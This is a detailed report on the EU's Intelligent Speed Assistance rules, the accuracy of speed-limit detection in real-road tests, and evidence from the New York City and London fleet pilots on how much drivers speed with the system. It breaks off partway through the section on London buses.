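# When imperfect AI assistance improves safety: evidence from Intelligent Speed Assistance and driver adaptation

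## What is Intelligent Speed Assistance, and what does EU law require?

Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) is a vehicle system that determines the local speed limit and informs, warns or restrains a driver who exceeds it. Every new car sold in the European Union has had to include it since July 2024. ISA misses some signs and sometimes shows the limit for a different road. Drivers also react to it in ways its designers did not intend, and some turn it off. ISA is a good case for studying whether an imperfect aid can still save lives when drivers adapt to it, because speed kills many people and the EU has put the same kind of aid into millions of cars.

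Close to 23,000 people died on EU roads in 2019, according to the memorandum that opens the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 23.6.2021* (2021), the version of the technical rules for ISA sent to the Council for scrutiny. The memorandum attributes 10 to 15% of all crashes and 30% of fatal crashes directly to speeding or inappropriate speed. Deaths had fallen to 19,900 by 2024, according to the Commission's later *Report on the Implementation of the EU Road Safety Policy Framework* (2026). If the 30% share still held, speed accounted for roughly 6,000 of those deaths.

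### How the system works

A forward-facing camera reads speed-limit signs as the car passes them. A satellite receiver locates the car on a digital map, which stores a limit for each stretch of road. The software uses these inputs to estimate the current limit. This estimate is called the perceived speed limit, and it may differ from the legal one.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules, gives numerical roadside signs precedence over any other information in the car. It lists machine learning among the possible inputs and describes the combination of a camera, satellite positioning and an up-to-date map as the state of the art, but it does not require that combination. A manufacturer may use a camera without a map if the system passes the approval test, which requires it to show the correct limit for at least 90%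 of the distance driven.

A camera cannot detect a change in the speed limit where no sign marks it. *Will Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) live up to its promise?* (Jost, 2022) describes a driver who leaves one motorway and joins another. The exit lane has a lower limit, and there may be no sign after the merge to mark the return to the higher one. A human driver knows the default motorway limit and speeds up, but a camera-only system may keep applying the exit lane's limit. Where there is a visible sign, the rules allow the system two seconds to register it after the car has passed, in which time a car at 130 km/h travels about 72 metres.

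The system then compares the perceived limit with the speed on the speedometer. When the driver exceeds that limit, the dashboard must show it as a mark on the speedometer, a picture of a road sign or plain text. A separate signal must indicate when the system has no limit to show, and if a guess is displayed, it must have a question mark next to the number.

After displaying the speed limit, ISA either warns the driver or restrains the car. Advisory ISA flashes a light, sounds a chime or vibrates the pedal, and leaves the speed to the driver. Intervening ISA resists or limits acceleration beyond the limit it has detected. *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, a notice from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group in Brussels, describes the usual form, in which the car cuts engine power at the limit and the driver can go faster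 by pressing the pedal further down. Cars with such systems have been on sale since 2015.

Both types differ from a fixed top-speed limiter, which holds a vehicle to a single maximum everywhere. Heavier vans and lorries in the EU already have one, set at 90 km/h, and ETSC (2026) calls for a 130 km/h version in lighter vans. A lorry with a 90 km/h limiter can still drive at 70 km/h through a village where the limit is 30. ISA is meant to deal with that situation, so it needs to know the local limit and, unlike a fixed limiter, can get it wrong.

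### Errors, adaptation and the net effect

A miss is the absence of a warning when the driver is exceeding the legal limit. Suppose roadworks have brought the limit down from 80 to 50 km/h and a truck hides the temporary sign from the camera. The driver passes the workers at 75 and gets no warning. A false warning is one given to a driver who is not exceeding the legal limit. The driver in Jost's example gets one while doing a lawful 110 on the new motorway, because the dashboard still shows 60 from the exit lane. A wrong perceived limit does not always cause a miss or a false warning. If the driver at the roadworks had noticed the cones and slowed to 45, the system's error would have made no difference, because 45 is below both limits.

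Behavioural adaptation is any change in users' behaviour that follows the introduction of an aid, other than the change the aid was meant to produce. Slowing down at the chime does not count, since the chime is meant to slow drivers down. A driver who stops looking for speed signs because the dashboard shows the limit has adapted, and will probably miss a roadworks sign if the camera does. Disuse means ignoring the aid or switching it off, as when a commuter presses the off button every morning before backing out of the drive.

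The net safety effect is the change in total harm after counting errors, adaptation and disuse. In an invented example, ISA slows enough drivers in one region to prevent 30 serious injuries a year. Drivers who no longer read signs cause four extra injuries, and drivers who brake on a fast road because of a false warning cause one more. The net effect is 25 fewer injuries. The figure of 30 already reflects disuse, and would have been higher if the commuter had left the system on.

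### What the rules require

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), usually called the General Safety Regulation, made ISA compulsory in the EU. At a minimum, Article 6 requires the system to be able to make drivers aware that they are over the limit, through the accelerator or other "dedicated, appropriate and effective feedback". Drivers must be able to switch it off, but it must come back on each time the vehicle is started. It must not prevent drivers from exceeding the speed it prompts. Its performance targets must aim to avoid or minimise errors under real driving conditions. The requirement covers cars, vans, buses and lorries. It has applied since 6 July 2022 to new types, meaning models up for approval for the first time, and since 7 July 2024 to all new vehicles.

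The European Parliament and the Council left the technical details to the Commission, which set them out in Delegated Regulation 2021/1958. Manufacturers can choose among four kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What the driver notices | Start, after the car exceeds the perceived limit | End, if the driver does not react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascaded acoustic warning | A flashing light, then a sound or a spoken message | Light within 1.5 seconds, sound after 3 to 6 seconds | Sound stops after 5 seconds at most |
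| Cascaded vibration warning | A flashing light, then a vibrating or stiffer pedal | Light within 1.5 seconds, pedal after 3 to 6 seconds | Pedal signal stops after 12 seconds at most |
| Pedal force alone | The pedal pushes back against the foot | Within 1.5 seconds | Stops after 20 seconds at most |
| Speed control | The engine delivers less power, wherever the foot is | Within 1.5 seconds | No time limit, but the driver can press through it |

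The Commission's text classifies an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot as a warning. Because the pedal resists acceleration, an assessment of ISA's effects should group it with intervening systems.

The delay before the sound is six seconds for a small excess over the limit, five at 10% over, four at 20% and three at 30% or more. If a driver settles at 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the light starts to flash within a second and a half. The sound begins at about four seconds and must end by nine, and the light can go out five seconds after that. The car may then stay silent for as long as the driver keeps to 60, so a persistent speeder may hear only one short reminder. The warning becomes available again when the speed drops below the perceived limit, when the perceived limit itself falls, or in some cases when the driver lifts off the pedal and presses it again.

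Drivers can override every version of Intelligent Speed Assistance that the EU permits, though speed control is harder to override than the others. It reduces power until the car settles at the perceived speed limit or up to 5 km/h below it, and holds it there until the driver presses the accelerator harder or deeper. Manufacturers may not make a full kick-down the only way to override it, unless the driver has chosen that stricter setting. After an override, speed control stays suspended until the car is back at the limit, the limit falls, or the driver has kept their foot off the accelerator for more than six seconds. On vehicles with an endurance brake, such as a retarder, using that brake also reactivates speed control.

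Drivers can also turn ISA off completely, or silence the warning and keep the display. Manufacturers may add a button that mutes a single warning. The Regulation lets drivers turn off emergency braking and lane keeping only one system at a time and through a sequence of actions. It does not require this for ISA, so one press of a button can be enough. ISA turns back on each time the car restarts, so a driver who wants it off has to press the button on every trip.

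This leniency reflects the lawmakers' expectation that ISA would sometimes be wrong. Recital 11 of the 2019 Regulation justifies the off switch by citing false warnings, and inappropriate feedback caused by bad weather or conflicting road markings. The Commission's own recitals also list missing, vandalised and misplaced signs and complicated or implicit restrictions, and conclude that ISA is a "best-effort driver assistance system" and that the driver is always responsible for obeying the limit. They add that the rules should not require ISA to interpret the limit better than an average human driver could. The EU therefore relies on the driver to notice and overrule a wrong perceived limit. This is a sensible way to keep a misread sign from becoming dangerous, but it also means that the safety benefit depends on when drivers choose to overrule the system, which they can do at any time.

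### Why a sound warning is enough

The cheapest way to comply is with a light and a chime, and this was the most disputed part of the rules. During the consultation, experts from the member states and other stakeholders asked how effective the cascaded acoustic warning would be and how much it would annoy people.

The Commission answered in its memorandum that not every vehicle can use every method, because the engine, the gearbox and whether the car is a hybrid all matter. The Commission therefore wanted several options that were comparably safe and effective. It rejected a display with no other warning because it estimated that this would be 20% less effective, as drivers miss visual alerts. It wrote that drivers respond very well to sound but find it annoying. The cascade was the compromise, with a light first and a brief sound only for drivers who do not respond.

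The memorandum then describes the four options as "equally safe and effective", but a few paragraphs later it concedes that there was no conclusive evidence on which of them would work better or annoy drivers less in real driving. Most of the available research came from laboratory simulations. Without conclusive evidence of how the options compare on the road, the claim that they are equally effective is unsupported. The engineering argument is better, but it would support an exemption for vehicles that cannot take an intervening system just as much as it supports a free choice for everyone.

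ETSC had wanted intervening ISA to be the standard. Jost, writing for ETSC, called the outcome an unsatisfactory compromise. In tests that ETSC commissioned, drivers found an audible warning irritating, and she expected many to switch it off, which would remove most of the benefit. She thought audible warnings would be especially bad in camera-only systems, because they would often be wrong and therefore more irritating. She blamed lobbying by ACEA, the main European carmakers' association, which had asked for a simple display of the speed limit instead of ISA and then, by her account, fought to keep digital maps optional.

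She estimates that intervening ISA could cut road deaths by 20% if all cars had it. That figure deserves some caution, because old cars leave the road slowly, so a fully equipped fleet is many years away, and drivers can switch off intervening systems too. ETSC is also an advocate in this dispute. Still, ETSC's central claim was a prediction about driver behaviour that anyone could check once the cars were on sale, and the Commission had no field evidence to counter it.

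Manufacturers have mostly chosen the cheaper option. Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham clarifies new EU vehicle safety regulation*, which relays guidance from the British vehicle research centre Thatcham Research, reports that most vehicles use only sound and light, while a few give feedback through the accelerator pedal. Arguments about whether ISA works in Europe today are therefore mainly about advisory ISA, while the larger estimates of lives saved tend to assume ISA that intervenes.

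### The reporting duty and the missing assessment

The Commission knew it was legislating ahead of the evidence, so it required manufacturers to collect data on how drivers use ISA. Under Article 4 of the Delegated Regulation, they must report the share of driving time or distance with ISA on and off, the extent to which drivers observe or override the perceived speed limit, and, where applicable, the average time between switching the system on and off. National approval authorities combine these figures and send them to the Commission, starting on 7 July 2024 and then at least every six months for two years. The Commission's consolidated text of September 2023 leaves this duty unchanged.

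These data could settle part of the argument with ETSC. Manufacturers have to break down the on and off figures by type of feedback, so the Commission can see whether drivers switch off the chime more often than the pedal. They don't have to break down the figures on observing and overriding the limit, which would show whether the chime slows drivers down. Article 4 also measures obedience to the limit the system perceives, so a driver who rightly ignores a false warning counts as overriding, as does one who speeds past a school.

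To protect privacy, the Commission lets manufacturers collect the data from test fleets or from owners who volunteer. These drivers may well leave ISA on more than the average buyer does, so the reported share of driving with the system on is more likely to be too high than too low.

Under Recital 9, the Commission was to assess how ISA performs with the different kinds of feedback by 31 December 2025. By then it should have received at least three rounds of data. Searches up to December 2026 found no published assessment. The Commission may have completed one and kept it internal, but the public has no official comparison of the four feedback options. In its February 2026 road safety report, the Commission wrote that driver assistance systems, including ISA, were "producing measurable safety benefits", but gave no figures there for ISA. The report's vehicle safety plans include an evaluation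 of the General Safety Regulation in 2027 but do not mention the assessment due in 2025.

Article 14 of the Parliament and Council's Regulation requires the Commission to report by 7 July 2027 on whether the safety systems work as intended, including specifically the accuracy and error rate of ISA under real driving conditions. The Commission can attach a proposal for new legislation. ETSC wants it to do so, arguing that some of the technical standards under the Regulation "fell short of expectations".

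There was already pressure for a stricter system in the summer of 2026. In *Évolution des systèmes d'aide à la conduite*, a written question to the French transport minister, the deputy Sébastien Saint-Pasteur asked whether France would push for active speed regulation instead of just a warning. Petrík (2026), in *Pípanie bola len predohra* ("The beeping was only a prelude"), told Slovak readers that the Commission was reportedly considering a new generation of ISA that could reduce engine power, and The Leader's *EU to take control of your speed by 2030* (2026) carried a similar story in Spain. Both are press reports, and no published Commission proposal has been found to support them. Manufacturers are already allowed to sell cars that cut engine power at the limit, so the change would be to make this compulsory. Removing the driver's ability to override the system would be a much bigger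 change, and the Commission could not make it alone because Parliament and the Council wrote that ability into the 2019 Regulation.

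## How often does the system get the speed limit wrong?

A car can pass the EU approval test while showing the wrong limit on a tenth of the distance it drives. Thatcham Research tested three cars on British roads in 2026. All three met that standard, but they showed the wrong limit at between one in ten and one in four of the places where the limit changed. The Commission has not yet reported on ISA's error rate, so the evidence comes from the approval rules and a few independent tests.

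### The approval test

The European Commission requires the system to perceive the correct speed limit over at least 90% of the distance driven, a measure called distance-based accuracy. Accuracy must also be at least 80% on each of three kinds of road: urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways together with other fast dual carriageways. A testing body (the "technical service") agrees a 400 km test route with the manufacturer and the approval authority. Each kind of road must make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the driving must be in the dark.

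The system can therefore get the speed limit wrong for 40 km of the route and still pass. If the route has the minimum 100 km of urban road, up to 20 of those 40 km can be urban.

A separate test checks whether the car reads individual signs within two seconds of passing them. The technical service chooses at least three signs with numbers on them, which must not be in the car's map, to imitate temporary signs at roadworks. It also tests at least three implicit signs, which change the limit without stating the new one, such as a sign at the edge of a town. The car has to get every sign right, but a system that reads only three signs in four still has a 42% chance of getting three in a row.

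The requirements apply only to signs that meet national standards for design, size and position and are not seriously damaged or covered. The car must also have a clear view of the sign for at least a second. The requirements exclude blinding sun, fog, heavy rain and snow, and do not count limits painted on the road as signs. Where a country's default limit varies with special conditions, such as the weather, the time of day, the season, a trailer or a newly qualified driver, the system can assume the most common case. For example, if a country lowers its motorway limit in the wet, a car that shows the dry-weather limit in drizzle still counts as correct.

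These exclusions make the score higher than it would be in everyday driving. When a hedge hides a 30 km/h sign, the stretch of road after it can be excluded from the calculation. ETSC raised this problem in its response to the Commission's 2020 draft, warning that accuracy on real roads could be significantly lower than in the test.

Many crashes also happen in bad conditions. Unger and Schubert (2018), in *Qualitative assessment of Intelligent Speed Adaptation (ISA) systems*, reviewed earlier systems for FIA Region I, a federation of motoring clubs. They estimated an average error rate of about 10% in dry, normal conditions and assumed 15 to 25% in rain or at night. Of the German crashes they examined, 52% happened on damp, wet or otherwise slippery roads and 42% in twilight or darkness. The error rates are for older systems, but the crash figures are a reason to test in worse weather.

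### Thatcham's road tests

Thatcham's team spent more than three weeks driving an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 just over 4,500 miles, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. Besides distance, they measured event-based accuracy, the share of speed-limit changes at which the system shows the correct new limit.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at limit changes |
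|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The MG's dashboard was wrong at about a quarter of the limit changes, but for only about 9% of the distance. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds, so slow readings do not explain the low event scores.

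All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in the UK. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) lists repeated readings of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. The fault is surprising because checking readings against a list of each country's legal limits would catch it. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's principal engineer for driver assistance, recommends such a filter.

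Three cars in one country are a small sample, although Thatcham considers their systems representative of 10% of those in new cars. Neither Auto Express nor Autocar gives the number of limit changes used to calculate the percentages, but over 4,500 miles there were probably enough that chance explains little of the gap between the two measures, which ranges from 8 percentage points for the BMW to 17 for the MG.

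Less formal tests have found similar differences between cars. In mid-2024, testers at the German site heise Autos had to switch off the system in an MG4 because it showed wrong limits so often, while a BMW iX2 made one mistake, on an overhead motorway sign in low sun (Schwarzer, *Traffic sign recognition and ISA*). In November 2026, Gibson's *Car ADAS megatest* tested speed assistance and other driver aids in seven big-selling cars for Auto Express. Walla's *הסינים וטסלה בתחתית* (2026), an Israeli report on that test, ranks models from the Chinese makers Jaecoo and Leapmotor last and mentions criticism of Tesla. That ranking covers driver assistance as a whole, so it does not update Thatcham's figures for speed limits.

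### Why the two measures disagree

Consider an invented 20 km drive with five stretches of road, each of which begins with a change of limit.

| Stretch | Length | Legal limit (km/h) | Limit shown (km/h) | Distance wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 8 km | 80 | 80 | None |
| Village | 1 km | 50 | 50 | None |
| Main road | 6 km | 80 | 50 for 300 m, then 80 | 0.3 km |
| Roadworks | 0.5 km | 50 | 80 | 0.5 km |
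| Main road | 4.5 km | 80 | 80 | None |

The car shows the wrong limit for 0.8 km out of 20, so its distance-based accuracy is 96%. It gets three of the five changes right, so its event-based accuracy is 60%. An error that the system soon corrects, or that falls on a short stretch, affects little distance but counts as a full event. The last stretch counts as a success, although the car shows 80 there only because it never detected the roadworks.

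Distance-based accuracy can also be lower than event-based accuracy. If the car's only mistake is to keep showing the village limit for the whole 6 km after the village, its event-based accuracy is 80% but its distance-based accuracy is only 70%. Camera-only systems are prone to this kind of error, as in Jost's motorway example.

Thatcham's two figures give a rough estimate of the length of each car's errors. If every error begins at a limit change, dividing the share of distance that was wrong by the share of changes that were wrong gives the average length of an error as a fraction of the average distance between changes. This is about a third for the MG (8.7 divided by 25.7) and about a sixth for the BMW. So the BMW made fewer and shorter errors, either because it corrected them sooner or because they fell on shorter stretches.

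Measuring accuracy by distance is a reasonable starting point for judging safety, because a driver who speeds is at risk for as long as the speeding lasts, and ISA can help only where it has the right limit. But some kilometres are much more dangerous than others. The roadworks in the example are 2.5% of the route and may well be the most dangerous part of it. Villages, school zones and roadworks are short, so a system could get the limit wrong at many of them and still score highly by distance.

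Event-based accuracy gives these places more weight, but it treats all errors alike. Missing the roadworks limit counts the same as showing 50 for 300 m too long, which at worst irritates the driver. A better measure of safety would count the errors that leave a speeding driver without a warning, and give more weight to those on dangerous roads. Thatcham's published results do not include such a measure.

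Event-based accuracy is probably the better guide to whether drivers trust the system. Drivers have often just seen the sign when the wrong number appears, and they are more likely to remember how many times the car was wrong than how many kilometres it was wrong for. Al-Ani told Auto Express that the regulation "doesn't properly reflect what a real customer will accept", and he blames the errors for drivers switching ISA off. That is plausible, but Thatcham's scores measure accuracy, not how drivers responded to errors. A score taken only at limit changes also misses false readings between them, such as a sudden 5 mph on an open road, which must be among the most annoying errors.

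### What causes the errors

Some errors occur because the camera cannot see or interpret a sign. Foliage or a passing truck may hide the sign, or it may be implicit, meaning that it sets a limit without showing a number. Implicit signs set 60% of speed limits in Europe, according to mapmakers' figures that ETSC cites, so a system that reads only numbers will often be wrong. Schwarzer reports that a Tesla Model Y did not recognise the signs at the edge of towns. Unless the map corrects the error, such a car can enter a town still showing the open-road limit. In Thatcham's test, the Tesla had trouble with LED signs. Cameras also misread other markings as speed limits, such as a symbol on the tarpaulin of a truck trailer.

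Where there are parallel roads or ramps, a small error in the satellite position can put the car on the wrong road in the map, as Unger and Schubert point out. A driver on a motorway may then get the limit for the service road beside it, or the other way round. A camera can make a similar mistake by reading a sign meant for an exit ramp.

Maps also go out of date. If a town lowers a limit from 50 to 30 km/h, a car with an old map will still show 50 unless its camera reads a new sign. Schwarzer writes that many cars get new map data only every year and a half. EU rules require manufacturers to offer updates at least once a year and to keep the system accurate for 14 years, but the updates have to be free for only the first seven. Owners of older cars may decide not to pay. Al-Ani said that the Tesla struggled in the countryside because its map data was worse there.

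At roadworks, the map usually has the permanent limit, so the system depends on the camera to detect the temporary one. If the camera misses the first sign, the perceived limit is too high. If there is no sign at the end of the roadworks, or the camera misses it, the dashboard may keep showing the lower limit long after the car has passed them.

Time-dependent limits are difficult because the condition is often on a small plate below the number. Suppose a sign outside a school sets a limit of 30 during school hours and the limit is otherwise 50. A camera that misses the plate will produce false warnings all evening. A system that relies on a map with only the usual limit of 50 will not warn a driver doing 35 or 40 as children arrive. ETSC asked the Commission to require systems to account for the time of day and year, since cameras can read the plates and the car has a clock. The Commission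 kept time of day and time of year on its list of conditions that a system may ignore when it works out a national default limit.

### What the driver experiences

When the system detects a limit lower than the real one, a driver who is obeying the law may get a false warning or, with speed control, lose power while overtaking. Some cars may also brake. The Commission's draft set no maximum deceleration, and ETSC asked for one to protect the vehicles behind. The final rules cap it at 3 metres per second squared. At that rate a car would slow from 110 to 60 km/h in under five seconds, which is still enough to surprise the driver behind.

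When the system's speed limit is too high, it may fail to warn a speeding driver. The driver may take the silence, or the number on the dashboard, as confirmation that their speed is legal, and a driver who has not seen the sign cannot notice the error. Complaints about ISA are therefore likely to be mostly about limits that are too low, even though the errors that leave speeding unchecked are mostly limits that are too high. Thatcham's published percentages do not separate the two kinds of error.

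The size of the error matters as well. The BMW had the best score on both measures, but Al-Ani said its errors were much larger than the Tesla's, which were usually 10 mph too high or too low.

Errors have more immediate effects when ISA sets the target speed for adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. A wrong reading then changes the car's speed without any action by the driver. Thatcham warns that implausible readings can cause harsh braking or acceleration and raise the risk of a collision. On a fast road, the main danger of a false 5 mph reading would be getting hit from behind, while a false 100 mph reading may make the car speed up.

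When cruise control is on, EU rules let manufacturers choose whether ISA slows the car to the detected limit or only warns the driver with the light and sound. ETSC wanted automatic slowing to be compulsory, with the driver still able to override it. That would help when the detected limit is right, but when it is too low, the car would slow unexpectedly instead of giving a harmless false warning. Automatic slowing makes more sense in a car like the BMW iX2, whose readings Schwarzer found good enough for comfortable driving on cruise control, than in the MG4.

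### Should the test be stricter?

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2020), a draft of the technical rules, set a stricter test than the final Regulation. In addition to a distance-based test, it required systems to identify the correct limit at 90% or more of the signs passed and give no more than two false readings per 100 km. The final Regulation omits both additional requirements, and its recitals do not explain why. In 2026, Al-Ani suggested that the minimum should probably be 90% event-based, which is roughly the sign requirement the Commission had dropped.

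ETSC thought even the draft was too weak. It asked for 99% at signs with numbers, arguing that drivers will not accept a system that fails to read signs they can easily read themselves. It asked for 95% for implicit signs and conditional limits, which are harder. It also wanted 95% by distance. On Thatcham's figures, the MG would fail ETSC's distance test, and only the BMW would pass the draft's 90% event test. The comparison is not exact, because the draft counted only signs in good condition and Thatcham scored the cars whenever the limit changed.

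ETSC also wanted the car to register a sign within 0.7 seconds instead of two. When a driver enters a 30 km/h zone at 50 km/h, the system may take two seconds to register the sign and another three to sound the warning. By then the car has travelled about 70 metres, and ETSC noted that it could pass through a whole school zone before the driver slows down.

The manufacturers' case for a lower bar rests largely on two points in the Commission's recitals, that some signs are bad and that ISA should not be expected to outdo a human driver. Manufacturers do not control the signs, and the Commission encourages governments to put up clearer ones, especially at junctions where even drivers cannot tell which limit applies. Cost also mattered, because only 60% of new cars in Germany had a navigation system in 2017, according to Unger and Schubert, and a test that cars could pass only with a good map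 would have made many cheaper models more expensive.

Bad signs cannot justify a low pass mark, because the test already excludes damaged, hidden and badly placed ones. The argument about technology was stronger in 2018, when a 10% error rate was normal in good conditions, than it is now that two of Thatcham's three cars are right for about 98% of the distance. Manufacturers could still object to ETSC's 99%, since the best of the three cars managed only 90.3% at limit changes on real roads. Bringing back the Commission's own 90% is much easier to justify. However, the Commission's recitals do not derive that figure from any estimate of lives saved, so it is not necessarily the accuracy ISA needs to reduce harm.

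Consumer ratings may put pressure on manufacturers before the law does. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of European cars, had rated the speed assistance in the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, the i5's sister model, as "adequate". Its earlier test included 60 miles on mixed roads. Autocar reports that its new test will cover around 1,200 miles in at least three European countries, with sensors recording how the car responds to different signs and conditions. In the United States, the IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), a draft from an insurer-funded safety institute, proposes to rate the display and warnings on a closed track. Track tests can show whether a warning works as intended, but not how often the car gets the limit wrong on public roads.

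## How much less do drivers speed with the system?

In New York City's municipal fleet, ISA cut the time drivers spent far above the speed limit by about two thirds. On two London bus routes, it cut the share of time buses spent above the limit in 20 mph zones from 15–18% to 1–3%. Both cities used intervening ISA that drivers could not turn off, so these results show its effect while it is working. The effect is probably much smaller in most new European cars, which have advisory ISA with an off button.

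### The New York evaluation

New York's Department of Citywide Administrative Services (DCAS), which manages the city's vehicles, began fitting them with ISA in 2022. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) measured how speeds changed. Four of the five authors worked for the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center and the fifth for DCAS.

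The device looked up the local limit on a digital map and stopped the vehicle from accelerating once it was 11 mph (18 km/h) over that limit, but it did not brake. A driver on a 25 mph street could therefore reach 36 mph before noticing any difference. DCAS allowed this margin to help drivers get used to the system. The city's speed cameras issue tickets at the same threshold, and the evaluators call anything faster "severe speeding".

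*New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation*, by DCAS analyst Landsman (2024), compared 270 vehicles with ISA against 270 without it. The ISA group consisted of 159 saloon cars, 50 school buses and a mix of vans, pickups and trucks. Each ISA vehicle had a control of the same make and model where possible, usually from the same year. The evaluation covered the 60 days before the device was activated and the 60 days after, with the same dates used for the control. Across both periods, the two groups drove about 895,000 miles, including 191,000 in vehicles with ISA working.

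Traffic and red lights make speeding impossible during most driving in New York, so most driving time doesn't show whether a driver wants to speed. The evaluators therefore counted only the time when a vehicle was going faster than 5 mph below the limit, which they call an "opportunity to speed". In a 25 mph zone, this means time spent above 20 mph, so a car moving at 12 mph behind a bus is excluded. After they also removed satellite errors and trips outside the city, 21% of the driving time was left.

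The table shows severe speeding as a share of that remaining time.

| Speed limit | Before ISA | With ISA | Change | Change in control vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0.70% | 0.35% | −50% | +5% |
| 30 mph | 3.47% | 1.58% | −55% | 0% |
| 35 mph | 13.56% | 4.86% | −64% | −7% |
| 40 mph | 9.09% | 4.20% | −54% | +7% |
| 45 mph | 4.29% | 0.98% | −77% | +3% |
| 50 mph | 5.38% | 0.98% | −82% | +16% |
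| All roads | 3.17% | 1.14% | −64% | +10% |

The 64% fall slightly understates the effect, because severe speeding rose by about 10% in the control vehicles. On the same trend, the ISA vehicles would have reached about 3.5% without the device, and their actual 1.14% is 67% below that.

DCAS did not assign the devices at random, and 108 of the control vehicles were not matched by agency, so the two groups may have done different work. Mileage also fell by 29% in the ISA vehicles and by 18% in the controls. If the ISA vehicles had simply made fewer trips on fast roads, severe speeding would have fallen even if the device had no effect. That cannot be the main explanation, because severe speeding fell by at least half at every speed limit. The two groups also started with almost the same level of severe speeding, 3.17% and 3.13%. The large fall in the ISA vehicles, with no fall in the controls,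 is good evidence that the device worked.

### What the 64% leaves out

The device had no measurable effect on speeding by less than 11 mph, as expected, since it did nothing at those speeds. Landsman reports that when drivers had the opportunity to speed, they spent about half their time over the limit and only 3% of their time severely speeding. ISA removed roughly two of the fifty percentage points of time spent over the limit.

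In its press release *Mamdani Administration Announces Traffic Deaths Are Near Lowest Levels in Recorded History* (2026), the city's transport department wrote that ISA had "virtually eliminated speeding" among fleet drivers. The evaluation supports this claim only if speeding means driving more than 11 mph over the limit and all driving counts, including time stuck in traffic. By that measure, vehicles with ISA stayed below the threshold 99.74% of the time. But severe speeding was already rare, and the same calculation gives about 99.3% before ISA. The fall in severe speeding is therefore a much better measure of the device's effect than the compliance rate.

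The reduction was also smallest where pedestrians are most likely to be. Yahoodik and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the margin is 11 mph at every speed limit, which is 44% of a 25 mph limit but only 22% of a 50 mph limit. They think drivers tend to speed in proportion to the limit. A driver who habitually goes 30% over the limit would do 65 mph in a 50 mph zone, where the device would intervene, and about 33 mph in a 25 mph zone, where it would not. The researchers propose testing a 20% margin, which would stop acceleration at 30 mph in a 25 mph zone.

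Percentage reductions can be misleading here too. Severe speeding fell by 82% on 50 mph roads, or 4.4 percentage points. It fell by 64% on 35 mph roads, but this was a drop of 8.7 percentage points because severe speeding was far more common there to begin with.

Some severe speeding remained because the device controlled only the accelerator. A vehicle could exceed the threshold while rolling downhill, or enter a 25 mph zone from a fast road while still slowing down.

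Drivers could also press a button to lift the restriction for 15 seconds in an emergency or when merging onto a highway. Streetsblog New York City's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023) reports that in the first four months, when only 50 vehicles had ISA, drivers pressed it more than 600 times in 133,400 miles, or about once every 220 miles. At 15 seconds per press, the restriction was off for around two and a half hours, or roughly 0.05% of the driving at most. DCAS said that drivers used the button most in the early weeks.

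DCAS also announced then that the average speed of the 50 cars had dropped from 26 to 14 mph. ISA is very unlikely to have caused much of this drop, because it acts only at or above the speed limit and most driving in the city is well below it. A change in where the cars were driven is a more likely explanation, since some of them had been on highways.

As in European cars, the device sometimes applied the wrong limit where roads ran side by side or one above the other. DCAS corrected these places by hand, marking areas on the map and assigning them the right limit. The evaluators also corrected the speed limits in their own data. A fleet manager with a few hundred vehicles in one city can correct the map by hand, but a private owner has to wait for the manufacturer to update it.

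### The habitual speeders

DCAS especially wanted to know whether ISA would restrain its worst drivers. In July 2024 it activated the device on a separate group of vehicles with a history of camera tickets or of speeding alerts from the city's tracking system. Yahoodik and colleagues compared 130 of these vehicles in the 30 days before activation and the 30 days after. Severe speeding fell by 49%, while speeding by less than 11 mph rose slightly. The rise may well be severe speeding that became milder, as when a driver who used to go 15 mph over the limit is held to 11 over.

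This result is weaker than the main one. The group had no controls, and the evaluators call the result preliminary. DCAS chose most of the vehicles because they had many recent speeding alerts, and vehicles picked after an unusually bad period tend to improve anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. A van that had a dozen alerts during a month of urgent night jobs will probably have fewer the next month, with or without ISA.

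The main study shows how large this effect can be. The evaluators split the vehicles into two halves based on their earlier severe speeding, then counted how many in each half improved. The published evaluation gives these figures only for vehicles with ISA, but Landsman's slides also give them for the control vehicles.

| Group | Worse half: share that improved | Better half: share that improved |
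|---|---|---|
| Main group, with ISA | 94.8% | 76.7% |
| Main group, controls | 60.9% | 44.0% |
| Habitual speeders, with ISA | 96.7% | 67.2% |

ISA clearly restrained the worse half of drivers, since 95% of them improved, compared with 61% of the worse half of the controls. Yahoodik and colleagues conclude that ISA can be especially effective for the drivers most prone to speeding, but it isn't clear that it helped them more than everyone else. In the ISA group, the worse half was more likely to improve than the better half by 18 percentage points, but the gap was 17 points among the controls, who had no device. Regression to the mean could therefore account for nearly all of the apparent extra benefit.

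The study also recorded data by vehicle, and city employees often share vehicles, so a "habitual speeder" may be a pickup with four different drivers.

### London's buses and support vehicles

London tried a stricter system several years earlier. Transport for London (TfL) tested ISA on bus routes 19 and 486 between May 2015 and January 2016, according to its programme manager Lupson (2016), in *Intelligent Speed Assistance*. In *London buses to trial speed safety technology*, TfL announced plans to equip 47 buses. The device stopped a bus from accelerating past the speed limit, with no margin. ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) on London Buses* adds that drivers could override it only in an emergency.

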